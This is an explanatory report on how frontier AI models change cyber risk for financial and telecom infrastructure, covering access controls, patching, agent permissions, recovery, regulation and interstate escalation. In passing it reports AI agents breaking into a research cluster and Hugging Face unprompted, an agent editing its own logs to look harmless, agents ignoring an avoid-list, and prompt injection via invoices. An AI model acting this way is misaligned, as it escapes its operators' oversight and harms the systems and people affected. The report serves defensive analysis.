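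The new members came from more than 15 countries. Yong names 14, seven of them in the EU: Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The European Systemic Risk Board confirms that the expansion did not reach every member state. A bank in an excluded country could still receive fixes from software suppliers that had access. But those suppliers would not look for mistakes in programs the bank had written itself, or in how it had set up the suppliers' software.

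### The export controls of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later the US government issued an export-control directive against foreign use of both, because officials were concerned that someone could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use the model to find vulnerabilities. Anthropic disabled access in response.

Yong writes that foreign users lost access to the models, but the European Board reports that Anthropic suspended them for all customers to comply, which effectively halted Glasswing. The Board's account fits better with the US commerce secretary's later decision to let 100 vetted American organisations, including banks, infrastructure providers and government agencies, use Mythos 5. Fable 5 stayed restricted.

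The government lifted the controls on 1 July, after Anthropic added a safeguard against the problem that had worried officials. Foreign users could then use both models again.

European defenders admitted on 2 June could have used Mythos 5 for three days at most before losing access for nineteen days. Their American competitors could apply for an exemption, but the Europeans had to wait. The gap was short for a repair programme that may take years, and no public evidence links it to a successful attack in Europe. The greater harm was to the defenders' confidence that their access would last.

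The Board concluded that EU institutions could not count on early access to future models. It worried that a foreign government might use access as leverage, and compared the situation with past export controls on encryption. Mistral is the EU's only prominent AI developer. The European Commission plans, according to Yong, to set up its own capacity to evaluate models in 2027 and to work with ENISA on a secure platform for testing AI for cybersecurity, but neither would replace a model that another country had withdrawn.

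The directive could stop a foreign criminal from using Fable 5, but it did not affect GPT-5.5, which had been on general sale since April, or any open-weight model. It was also a blunt response to a fault in one product's filters, since Anthropic fixed it within three weeks. But officials may reasonably have preferred to stop access while nobody knew how serious the problem was.

### Protecting the weights

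All the controls described so far work only if the developer is running the model. A thief who copied the model's weights (its parameters) could run it without any of them. The theft would have roughly the same effect as publishing the weights, except that only the thief and the thief's customers would have them.

Under Anthropic's 2024 plans for protecting its model weights, no employee has permanent access to them. Anyone who needs access must give a reason, get a colleague's approval and confirm the request with a physical security device, and the access lasts only for a limited time. The company also planned to give researchers tools for working without touching the weight files, and to plant fake weights that would set off an alarm if an intruder opened them.

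The large size of a model's files also makes them harder to steal if the company limits how fast data can leave its network. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Copying it over the network would take about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second, but about three months at one megabit a second, which would give security staff far longer to notice. The limit offers less protection against someone who can carry the files out on a storage device.

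Insiders are a known gap in developers' security. In May 2025 Anthropic changed its policy so that the security standard it was then preparing to meet no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders or employees working for a state. Companies also cannot reliably keep out the best state hackers. According to Blockchain News, a report by the research organisation RAND, which Anthropic cited when it rewrote its policy, found that security good enough to stop them was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

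In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in less than 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations with Claude. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its programme for reporting security flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards (eSecurity Planet, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems*, 2026).

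The incident suggests that separating the weights from the office systems worked, or at least that these agents did not get past the separation. It is weaker evidence that the separation would stop a determined thief, because an intruder who can read staff messages may learn who has access to the weights and how they ask for it. Developers also have to consider their own agents as possible intruders, since OpenAI's agents took full control of one of the company's research clusters in July.

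### Safer tests

A developer or government has to test a model's hacking ability to know whether it has crossed a threshold. These tests are dangerous, as the summer's break-ins showed.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its riskiest cyber tests after its own incident. By 1 October it had resumed most of its work under new rules, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It had tightened control of agents' internet access, begun monitoring tests while they ran, and reconsidered how it designed the tasks and the networks around them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped with the changes, which AISI described as the first phase of the work.

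Live monitoring might have helped most at OpenAI, where agents exchanged messages for days before anyone intervened. Restricting internet access is a harder tradeoff because it makes testing safer but can deprive the agent of tools a real attacker has, so a low score is weaker evidence of what the agent could do outside the test.

Australian government guidance, *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), recommends giving test agents few permissions and passwords that expire quickly, and rehearsing an emergency shutdown. It warns testers against relying only on instructions to the agent or on the model's own safeguards. That advice seems sound, since Anthropic's testers told Claude it had no internet access when it did.

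Outside testers also depend on developers for access to models. In September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were not going to let AISI test new models, according to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (2026). It was Anthropic's second refusal in a month. OpenAI's refusal can't have lasted long, because by 1 December the institute had tested GPT-6.2 Astra with the model's safeguards off. According to Johnson, Anthropic has given METR and other outside evaluators access to its models similar to what its employees have. These evaluators may see more than a government laboratory does, but Anthropic can change the terms of their access.

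### From voluntary tests to a power to block

The US government has also relied on developers' cooperation. The Trump administration had scrapped earlier AI security reviews as too burdensome, but began to reconsider after Anthropic withheld Mythos, according to Cybersecurity Dive. An executive order of 2 June called for a framework to test how well advanced models can hack. Stanciuc reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026) that officials had completed the framework by the beginning of August, but that developers may decline to take part. The AI Security Institute has no power to compel them either. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it argued that progress had outpaced several risk-management practices, but said it was seeking shared rather than mandatory standards.

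Members of Congress have put forward three proposals that would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) from Transformer, a news site that covers AI policy. None was law as of 4 December.

| Proposal | Main difference from the others |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
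| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, and developers would be liable for unintended harm to outsiders |

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. In February, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task that models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Even if it grew no faster than that, it would increase about fourteenfold in 18 months. A law passed now would therefore apply to models very different from those its drafters had in mind.

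The proposals also differ from what developers want. Anthropic had circulated its own draft bill, which would let the government block a model only if it convinced a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates thought this was too weak, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). A model used for hacking might never meet this test, because the harm it does could come from thousands of separate thefts.

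Amodei has since suggested letting a federal testing centre decide when developers should pause training. He prefers this to limits on computing power because a company that wants to resume training has a reason to make its model safer. Such pauses would work only on companies the government can regulate. An American regulator could stop OpenAI from releasing a model, for example, but could not recall Kimi K3.1 Pro.

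### Does restriction buy enough time?

Supporters of restriction argue that defenders need time to repair flaws before attackers have a comparable model. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in important software, and the internet company Cloudflare found about 2,000 flaws in its own systems, 400 of them serious.

Anthropic's head start over open-weight models lasted several months. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which roughly matches Mythos 5, in November, about seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and five after it released Mythos 5. But the public could buy access to a somewhat weaker model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, only 16 days after the Mythos Preview announcement. On ExploitGym, which tests whether models can turn known vulnerabilities into exploits, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 120 tasks, about three-quarters as many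 as Mythos Preview's 157, although its safeguards kept it from helping the public with everything it was able to do.

Defenders have made only partial use of the time. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, more than 99% of the vulnerabilities it had found were still unpatched. That was to be expected at the start, but in October, when Anthropic (2026) launched a programme to protect critical infrastructure and open-source software, it conceded that risk had still not fallen enough. Flaws had become easy to find, but the maintainers of much of the affected software had too few people to deal with those the models found.

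Critics of restriction object that a head start for some organisations can leave others worse off. The European Board points out that attackers can study a new patch to find the flaw it repairs. So when a large bank's supplier issues a fix found with Mythos, every customer has to install it quickly, including small banks with no such model and perhaps two people to do the work. The Board adds that licences and specialist staff cost a small institution nearly as much as a large one, and suggests that financial firms could share the cost of using these models for defence.

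Restricting access also raises the question of who should decide who gets it. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios. A private company was in effect choosing which banks could inspect their software with the best tool available, and it had no obligation to explain its choices. Independent tests have since shown that the model's danger was real, although some critics had accused Anthropic of exaggerating it to advertise its product. Anthropic still had a commercial interest in which customers it admitted.

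Critics make a stronger case for admitting more defenders than for removing the restrictions. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview without safeguards in April, criminals would have got it on the same day as small banks, few of which had the staff to use it. Anthropic reported finding no malicious hacking on its Mythos or Fable models up to August. This suggests that vetting and filtering kept most attackers on weaker models, though the company may have missed some cases. The October programme's open applications are a reasonable answer to part of the complaint, but they don't help a bank whose government falls out with Washington. Such a bank may be safer depending on an open-weight model, even if it is a few months behind.

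## How can exchanges, banks and network operators protect themselves?

Limits on who can use the strongest models give banks, exchanges and network operators some extra time to get faster at repairing flaws, restrict what agents inside their systems can do, and prepare to rebuild after a successful attack. Most of these measures are older than language models, but attackers now move much faster, and some defences can't match that speed without causing failures of their own.

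### The race between patch and exploit

A company is exposed from the moment attackers have a working exploit until it installs the patch. Suppose a bank needs 14 days to install a patch after its release. If attackers need 30 days from the release to build an exploit, the bank installs the patch 16 days before the exploit is ready. If they need only one day, the bank is exposed for 13 days, even though it patches just as quickly.

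Many organisations take much longer than 14 days. The rating agency Moody's found that flaws attackers are already known to be using take a median of 87 days to patch (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). Yong cites figures from the telecoms company Verizon showing that in 2025, before the strongest models existed, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the critical flaws on the US cyber agency's list, down from 38% a year earlier. Unpatched software had also become the most common way for attackers to get in, accounting for 31% of breaches, compared with 13% for stolen passwords.

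Two delays used to give defenders time to fix a serious software flaw before attackers could exploit it. First, a researcher who finds such a flaw usually tells the software's maker in private and waits, often for 90 days, before publishing it. Second, attackers then needed time to turn the published description into an exploit, but this delay has nearly disappeared. A patch shows which lines of code changed, and according to the European Systemic Risk Board, current models can reportedly use this to produce a working exploit in much less than a day. For some critical systems, testing and installing a patch will always take longer than that.

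On 1 September 2026, Martin reported that software makers were issuing more patches but that nobody had yet seen widespread exploitation of the newly disclosed flaws. That same morning, an attacker with a few hundred agents launched a campaign against a print-management program, using two flaws disclosed days earlier. The agents had gone from an empty workspace to a first victim in under four hours. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), published by an investment firm, reports that the security firm GreyNoise eventually counted 395 victims, half of them schools, in 48 countries. An organisation on a 14-day patching schedule would have been exposed for about ten days.

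Seven weeks later, attackers were trying out two flaws in PHP, a language behind many websites, 12 hours before the fix came out. Even immediate patching can't prevent attacks that begin before a fix is available. Dick O'Brien of the security company Symantec argues that firms should assume attackers will exploit a flaw and plan beyond patching (Coker, 2026, *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era*). Until a patch is ready, firms can switch off the vulnerable feature, disconnect the machine from the internet, or separate it from anything valuable. Symantec sells products for this purpose, but the timing of these attacks supports the advice. It's hardest to apply to a system that must stay connected to do its job, such as a payment gateway.

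### How a hurried patch causes an outage

Engineers first test a patch on a copy of the system, because other programs depend on the one being changed and the test can find faults before customers do. A patch that works on the manufacturer's machines may still slow down a bank's database or break a connection to an old ledger.

Suppose a bank installs 100 urgent patches a year. If it tests each one for two weeks first, one in 200 causes an outage, which means one outage every two years. If it installs them on the first day, one in 50 does, which means two outages a year. If AI triples the number of flaws that need urgent patches, a bank that installs them on the first day would have six outages a year.

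Malicious acts made up a fairly small share of major incidents at euro area banks from early 2025 to the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026). A supervisor who pushes every bank to patch within hours could therefore prevent some attacks but cause more accidents, which already account for most incidents. That may still be the right choice if attacks become much more common, but the past data aren't enough to decide.

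Engineers can reduce the conflict by installing a patch on 1% of the machines and watching them for an hour before continuing, with the old version ready to restore. Many network routers can similarly restore their previous settings unless the engineer confirms the new ones within a few minutes, which protects against a change that cuts off the engineer's own access. Yong notes that the Institute of International Finance, a banking industry group, has proposed that regulators and customers tolerate more planned downtime and treat it as a sign of responsible security. For exchanges that are extending their trading hours, this would mean giving up some of the added hours if a serious flaw appears.

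### Does AI favour attack or defence?

Aldasoro and colleagues argue that the costs may favour attackers even if both sides adopt the new models equally quickly. A defender has to protect every system all the time because an attacker needs only one way in. Suppose a bank has 1,000 systems that outsiders can reach, and each has a 0.1% chance of containing a flaw that an agent could exploit. The chance that at least one system has such a flaw is 63% (1 − 0.999^1000). If the bank spends heavily and halves the risk in every system, the chance is still 39%.

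After breaking in, an intruder has to take several more steps, and the defender needs to notice only one of them. If there are five steps, each with an independent 30% chance of detection, the bank catches the intruder 83% of the time (1 − 0.7^5). The bank loses this advantage if an agent finishes all five steps before anyone reads the alarm, so faster detection may help a bank more than a small improvement in its outer defences. Agents can also help defenders work faster. After the break-in by OpenAI's agents, Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

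The clearest sign of a benefit to defenders is that the number of security flaws Firefox's developers fixed each month rose sixfold after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Each fix removes a flaw for everyone who installs the update. If old code contains a limited number of flaws, defenders could eventually find most of them, leaving attackers fewer to exploit. Aldasoro and colleagues leave open whether the pace will last, since newer models may find flaws that earlier ones missed. Firefox is also an unusually favourable case, because its developers have the source code and can send updates straight to users. A bank with 30-year-old settlement software may have neither the original programmers nor a safe time to restart it.

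Economists at the European Central Bank (ECB) think attackers have the advantage for now. *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (Wendelborn and colleagues, 2026) contrasts cheap attacking agents with defenders who have to pay for the most advanced models, follow rules on using them, and wait for decisions that regulation slows down. The economists also found that Chinese models had matched Mythos on simpler hacking tests within four months, according to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026). Only the most advanced models could complete harder tests, but that is less reassuring now that the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly matches Mythos 5.

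The economists' figures on actual attacks are weak evidence about the balance between attackers and defenders. They come from a public database limited to attacks that have a political dimension or involve critical infrastructure, so they leave out many ransomware attacks carried out for money. The database also widened its criteria in February 2023, which explains part of the later rise.

The European Systemic Risk Board expects attackers to have a decisive advantage in the short to medium term and defenders to gain more in the long term, as happened with earlier technologies. The forecast is plausible for software whose makers can find and fix flaws quickly. It may take much longer to come true for telephone equipment and old banking systems, because their owners can't replace them that quickly.

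### Controls on a connected agent

A firm has more control over the risk from agents it connects to its own systems than over the risk from outside attackers. Yong reports that financial authorities want a few specific additions to existing rules to cover such agents. Firms should keep an inventory of their agents, log what they do, limit the tools, data and outside systems each can reach, require human approval for high-impact actions, and have a reliable way to stop an agent.

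Under least privilege, an agent that pays invoices would have only the permissions it needs to read invoices and prepare payments. It couldn't edit suppliers' stored account numbers, approve its own payments or create new users. In the Indian payment frauds, attackers changed business records and let the ordinary payment process send the money. An agent with permission both to change a supplier's account number and to pay that supplier could do the same by mistake.

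A limit on an agent's payments has to be built into the payment system, where the agent can't change it. A written instruction is a poor substitute because the agent may ignore it. According to Ezra and Zhang, the agents in the print-management attack had a list of 28 countries to avoid and ignored it.

A bank can help contain an agent that could get around its permissions by running it on a separate network, whose only route to the payment system is through a program that accepts just a few types of request. The same design gives some protection against prompt injection. For example, one agent reads emailed invoices and passes on only the invoice number and amount. A second program, which never sees the emails, checks both against the purchase order. Instructions hidden in an email can still cause the agent to pass on a wrong amount, but they can't reach the program that releases the money.

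Activity logs should be kept on a separate system where entries can be added but not deleted. In one of the AI Security Institute's tests, an agent edited its own earlier activity to look harmless, so a log that the agent can rewrite is poor evidence. Logs should also include what the agent read before it acted. Otherwise, investigators who find a strange payment may be unable to tell whether it came from a planted instruction or a simple error.

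Human approval works only for a small number of actions. If an agent prepares 1,000 payments a day and a careful check takes two minutes, checking them all takes more than 33 hours, and staff will soon approve everything without checking. If people check only the 20 largest or most unusual payments, the work takes 40 minutes. Any size threshold should apply to the total sent to each recipient, since an agent could otherwise split one large payment into many small ones. The person approving should also see the actual payment instruction from the bank's system and not just the agent's summary, which could be wrong in the same way as the payment.

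A firm can reliably stop an agent by cancelling its passwords and blocking its connections. An instruction to stop works only if the agent follows it, and closing one copy may leave others running. Stopping an agent partway through a job can also do harm. If it has changed the settings on only half of a network's base stations, the two halves may be unable to work together, so engineers need a tested way to complete or reverse the change.

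The attack on Viasat's modems showed why network operators may benefit most from limiting how many machines one command can reach. If a management system accepts changes to no more than 1% of base stations an hour, a bad instruction from an agent, an intruder or a tired engineer affects only a few towns before someone notices. Under the same limit, an urgent patch takes about four days to reach every station, so operators need a way to lift the limit that is itself protected from misuse.

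### Limits on trading

Since 2011, the Securities and Exchange Commission's market access rule has required US brokers with direct access to an exchange to run pre-trade controls. These must block orders that would take a customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit. They must also block orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they repeat an earlier order. The broker must control these checks itself, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule.

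Suppose a fund lets an agent hold at most $50 million of shares and blocks any order priced more than 2% away from the proper market price. The worst the agent can do at once is buy $50 million of shares at 2% too much, which loses about $1 million. The agent's speed makes no difference, because its next order fails once it reaches the cap, whether that takes an hour or a tenth of a second.

These limits miss several kinds of loss:

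- **Repeated trading.** If the agent buys at 2% too much and sells at 2% too little, it loses about $2 million and is back under the cap. After 20 rounds it has lost $40 million. A cap on total losses or daily turnover would stop this.
- **A moving reference price.** If the 2% applies to the last trade and the agent's own orders set that price, ten steps of 2% raise it by about 22%.
- **A fall in the market.** If the shares drop 10% after the agent buys them at a fair price, the fund loses $5 million without any bad order.
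- **Other firms.** If 100 funds with the same limits all sell $50 million of shares together, the market has to absorb $5 billion of sales, and every broker's checks show normal activity.

A limit also needs an automatic control to enforce it. According to the Commission's order against Knight Capital, the account in which the unwanted shares piled up in 2012 had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked it to any automatic control. The firm ended up with positions worth several billion dollars. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the Commission's first case under the market access rule.

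Exchanges use circuit breakers to pause trading when prices move sharply, which can catch problems that no single broker can see. For the largest US shares, trading normally has to stay within 5% of the average price over the previous five minutes. If a share's price is stuck at the edge of that range for 15 seconds, trading in it pauses for five minutes. A fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 index halts the whole market for 15 minutes, except near the close, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

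A trading pause gives people time to find out whether the news is real or a program has gone wrong, but it can also make things worse. On 24 August 2015, the pause rule for individual shares and funds caused 1,278 pauses in 471 of them. Traders couldn't work out what some funds were worth while the shares those funds held weren't trading, so buyers stayed away. Agents trading on the same news could also set off many pauses at once.

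A kill switch cancels all of a firm's open orders and blocks new ones. Knight would have avoided most of its losses if someone had used one in the first minutes. However, a kill switch doesn't reverse completed trades, and it can interrupt a strategy partway through. If it stops an agent that has bought $50 million of shares but hasn't yet sold futures to offset the risk, the firm is left with all of that risk.

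### Recovering after an attack

In his letter to the G20, Bailey asked financial firms to be able to restore critical systems and data from "bare metal", which means starting with empty computers. Engineers reinstall the operating systems, then the login system, then the applications and their settings, and finally the data. They rebuild systems this way when an intruder may have left hidden access in the existing software, because a repaired machine could let the intruder back in.

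Restoring systems after an attack takes a long time even with good backups. If a bank has to rebuild 5,000 servers and each takes an engineer two hours, fifty engineers working ten hours a day would need 20 days. Copying 500 terabytes of data over a 10-gigabit connection adds more than four and a half days if the bank can't do it at the same time. Automatic installation can greatly shorten the rebuilding, provided the attacker hasn't damaged the installation system too. Martin reported that in the worst case in Britain's National Risk Register, an attack overwrites the hard drives of financial infrastructure, and restoring the systems could take years.

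Backups have to be out of the intruder's reach, usually offline or in storage that nobody can alter for a fixed period. A clean backup is harder to identify after slow tampering. If someone has been changing balances for three months, last night's copy contains the changes too, and the copy from before the attack lacks three months of real payments. The bank then has to replay the genuine transactions from a separate record and compare the result with other banks' records. Many US banks use Sheltered Harbor, a scheme in which they store customers' account data every night in an isolated vault and in a common format. Another institution could use the data to give customers access to their money while the bank rebuilds.

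Clearing houses and settlement systems face a much stricter deadline. Under global guidance from 2016, they should plan to resume critical operations within two hours of a disruption and complete settlement by the end of the day. US rules set the same two-hour goal for the most critical market systems and give exchanges until the next business day to resume trading. These targets suit a power failure, because the backup site still has correct data. If an attacker has tampered with the data, an operator that reopens in two hours may spread false records to all its members. The 2016 guidance therefore allows operators to use their judgement about when to resume.

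Until the systems are working again, staff can do some of the work by hand. Twenty people who each enter a payment every three minutes would send 4,000 payments in a ten-hour day. A bank that normally sends 100,000 would manage only 4% of them, so it needs to decide in advance which to send first. It could prioritize the largest payments to protect other banks' cash, or wages to protect households. Staff also need printed contact lists, phones on more than one network and advance permission to use the slower routes.

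Firms can test these protections by practising them together. In 2024 the ECB ran a test based on a hypothetical attack that had damaged the databases of banks' core systems. It asked 109 banks how they would respond, and made 28 of them carry out an actual recovery. Bailey wants firms and their suppliers to prepare for a harder case, in which several firms or a shared technology fail at the same time. Only a joint exercise can show whether a shared supplier could help all its customers at once.

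### What authorities now expect

Financial authorities have mostly told firms to apply existing rules more quickly. Bailey's letter has no legal force, because the Financial Stability Board can only make recommendations to its members. According to ABA Banking Journal's *FSB chair urges financial institutions, tech providers to prepare for AI risks* (2026), the letter asks firms to expect more vulnerabilities and faster patching, besides recovery. Yong found much the same advice from authorities in Australia, Canada, Hong Kong, Japan and elsewhere. They want boards that can decide quickly, faster patching, and more attention to recovery because break-ins are more likely to succeed.

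The EU has the most detailed binding law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. Financial firms must report a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after discovering it. Selected firms must let testers imitate real attackers on their live systems at least every three years. Firms must also keep a register of their technology suppliers, and EU authorities directly oversee the suppliers they consider critical. The ECB has also told euro area banks to submit plans by 31 October 2026 for dealing with the threat from new AI models, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability*.

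In November, the Bank of England and Britain's two main financial regulators published non-binding practices for coping with the shrinking time between the discovery of a software flaw and an attack, as Financial News reported in *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026). In June, a joint group of British authorities and firms had warned that the time allowed for repairs would fall from weeks to days, and sometimes hours. British firms do have a binding duty to keep disruption to important services within a limit they set themselves.

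US federal regulators have emphasised flexibility. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wants banks to be able to adopt AI in ways that suit their own business. New York's financial regulator has issued more specific guidance on how to reduce exposure to attack, detect threats and recover. An executive order set up Gold Eagle, a federal clearing house that coordinates the discovery, checking and patching of flaws across critical infrastructure, including banks.

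Telecom security rules differ between countries. Britain's 2022 regulations require network operators to install patches within an appropriate time. Someone sufficiently senior must approve any delay beyond 14 days and record the decision in writing. Fines can reach 10% of turnover. The EU's NIS2 directive requires operators to manage cyber risks and give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. In January 2025, after the Salt Typhoon break-ins, the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that phone companies had a legal duty to secure their networks against unlawful access. It withdrew the ruling that November and chose to rely on the companies' cooperation.

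| Rule or guidance | Binding? | Time limit or target |
|---|---|---|
| Financial Stability Board letter, August 2026 | No | None |
| DORA (EU finance) | Yes | Major incident reported within 24 hours of discovery |
| UK financial practices, November 2026 | No | Not a fixed deadline |
| US bank incident rule | Yes | Serious incident reported within 36 hours |
| UK telecom security regulations | Yes | Senior decision needed for patches that take over 14 days |
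| NIS2 (EU telecoms and other sectors) | Yes | Early warning within 24 hours |

The binding rules mostly set deadlines for reporting. The only deadline for patching is Britain's 14 days. A short legal deadline would be risky, because operators would have to meet it even when a patch was faulty. But if an exploit takes a day to develop, an operator can comply fully with the British rule and still be open to attack for 13 days.

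### Is it enough to do the same things faster?

Yong concludes that the new models do not change the foundations of cyber resilience, but that firms need to carry out established practices much faster and more intensively. The attacks in Mexico, South Korea and India are good evidence for this, because the attackers mostly exploited unpatched software and ordinary security lapses. Following the existing rules properly would have stopped much of what they did.

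The European Systemic Risk Board is more pessimistic. In June it raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" to "severe", and it says that no fully effective framework exists for reducing the new risk (*Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system*, 2026). Under current practice, firms assess each flaw separately and repair the most dangerous first. If hundreds of critical flaws are found at once, the assessments themselves delay repairs. Minor flaws then wait even longer, although agents can combine them in an attack.

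Speed also depends on suppliers and on the volunteers who maintain some open-source software. About one in five cyber incidents at euro area banks already starts with an outside supplier. DORA's register should help authorities see which suppliers many banks share, but the Board warns that it may miss companies further down the supply chain and that some financial firms don't have to keep a register.

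The two positions are closer than they sound, because Yong also calls for better mapping of shared suppliers and for testing with them. They differ mainly over how much each firm can achieve by executing better. The ECB's latest annual review of banks is discouraging on this point. It found cyber and technology weaknesses at 92% of them and gave nearly three-quarters poor scores (Walker, 2026, *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*). A supervisor could fairly reply that banks should first do what the rules already require, but most of these banks had been under DORA for well over a year, and the same staff are now supposed to do the work in days instead of weeks.

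The Board has the better argument on shared software, because each firm has too little incentive to look for flaws in it. Suppose it costs $50,000 to search a widely used program for flaws, and the search saves each of 200 banks $1,000 in expected losses. Together the banks gain $200,000, but no single bank has a reason to pay for the search alone. Aldasoro and colleagues use similar reasoning to argue for joint scanning and sharing the results, and Gold Eagle is an attempt to organise this in the United States. The economists at the ECB want banks, AI developers, software suppliers and the maintainers of open-source programs to plan and test together. They also suggest that households keep enough cash at home to manage for a while if payments stop.

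## Could AI cyberattacks on this infrastructure escalate into conflict between states?

AI cyberattacks could escalate into conflict between states, though governments have rarely used force in response to a cyberattack alone. They have usually responded with sanctions, criminal charges or hacking of their own. An agent that attacked a bank or a telephone network would be most dangerous when two governments already expected to fight, because they would have little time to find out who had sent it and why. The conflict could then intensify or spread even if neither government wanted it to.

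### An intruder in the clearing house

Suppose warships from two rival countries, A and B, collide and sailors die. Three days later, engineers at A's clearing house find an agent in their network. It has copied manuals for the settlement system and located the machines that could shut that system down, but it hasn't changed anything.

Engineers who find an intruder can't tell whether the intruder is spying or preparing for sabotage. A serious cyberattack usually requires long reconnaissance inside the target, which looks to the defender like ordinary espionage, according to *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), a study of how a crisis between the United States and China might escalate. The intruder's purpose can also change. The hackers who cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine in 2015 may have started out as spies.

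An agent's purpose is especially hard to infer. A human spy short of time copies the most useful files, and that choice hints at what the spy is after. An agent can copy and map nearly everything with little effort, so its choice of files reveals less. A new instruction could also switch it from reading records to wiping them within minutes.

A's leaders will therefore rely heavily on what they already believe about B. Suppose 90% of saboteurs would look for the shutdown controls, and so would 30% of spies. In a quiet year, A assumes that 5% of B's intrusions are preparation for sabotage, and finding that an intruder looked for the controls raises the probability to 14%. After the collision, A starts from 30%, and the same discovery raises it to 56%. Defenders also search harder during a crisis, so they are more likely to find an old intrusion when A's leaders are already more suspicious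 of B.

State A has so far only assumed that State B sent the agent. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) separates three questions: which state's system acted, who deployed it, and who commanded the deployment. Answering one does not settle the others. The Tallinn Manual, a guide by legal experts to how international law applies to cyber operations, warns that the fact that an attack came from a government's computers is "usually insufficient evidence" against that government.

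Investigators often recognise hacking groups by their habits. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), in *When AI Agents Attack*, expect agents to make this harder, because one operator can run thousands of them and they may generate false clues. But some agents leave better evidence than a person would, because the model's developer can examine the accounts that used it. The developer can't do this if the attacker ran an open-weight model privately. According to an article on Just Security, Taiwan reported a "first-of-a-kind" AI-assisted attack in August 2026 but could say only that it suspected groups linked to China.

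A's leaders then have to choose a response, and *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* treats four as possible. They might strike first because they fear an attack. They might use force for several reasons, of which the discovery is only one. They might decide that B is bluffing. Or they might take the threat seriously but hold back because a war would be too damaging.

An agent leaves less time for this choice. On Zero Energy, the fastest takeover took about five hours. The United States and Britain took almost eight months to publicly blame Russia for NotPetya, a destructive program Russia released in Ukraine in June 2017. A's ministers can't wait that long if they think the settlement records might be gone by evening. They can gain time by disconnecting the clearing house and closing the market for a day. That would be expensive, but it would not harm B, so it is a much safer first step than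 a strike.

If A retaliates, the damage may spread beyond B. NotPetya reached companies around the world and reportedly caused more than $10 billion in damage, and the attack on Viasat disconnected customers across Europe. An agent that looks for new routes could spread from a bank in B to a supplier in a third country, whose government would then have its own grievance against A. B's engineers would also have the same trouble working out the purpose of A's agent when they found it.

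### An agent that exceeds its orders

Perhaps B had told its agent only to read documents, but the agent overloaded A's settlement database while trying to get around a locked system. To A, this would look like an attack on its market during a naval crisis. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being told to, and a military agent could overstep in a similar way.

B could truthfully say that the agent had strayed, but a government that had ordered the attack would say the same. To prove its claim, B might have to hand over the agent's logs, which would reveal how it got in. Under the international law of state responsibility, a state is responsible for the actions of its officials and agencies even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. Courts have not settled how this applies to an agent, but B would struggle to deny responsibility for software its own military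 had launched.

According to Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*, past cyber operations rarely escalated, partly because people ran them and could pause, redirect or abort them. The article says highly autonomous agents are unlikely to end states' general preference for restraint, but warns that they can fail in unfamiliar ways. It also warns that an operation that spread too far, or seemed to target nuclear command systems, could start a crisis before anyone had explained it. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, described a similar danger before such agents existed. A state that mistook spying for an attack on its nuclear forces might feel pressure to use them before it lost them.

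### Why states have usually held back

The history of cyberattacks is more reassuring than these scenarios. Researchers writing for the Council on Foreign Relations found little evidence of escalation despite many operations, and concluded that even hostile states tend to fear the consequences of going too far. Attacks on finance fit this pattern. Iranian hackers flooded the websites of US banks with traffic in 2012, and the United States responded in 2016 with criminal charges against seven Iranians.

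Hacking may help governments avoid violence. *What do we know about cyber escalation?* (Jensen and Valeriano, 2019) uses simulations and surveys to argue that hacking offers leaders a way out of a confrontation. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off air strikes, and US forces hacked Iranian military systems instead.

Healey and Jervis (2020) agree that hacking can release pressure in fairly peaceful times, but think the risk of escalation can rise quickly as relations worsen. In May 2019 Israel responded to hacking with physical force, bombing a building that it said housed Hamas hackers. The two sides were already exchanging rockets and air strikes, so the hacking did not start the fighting.

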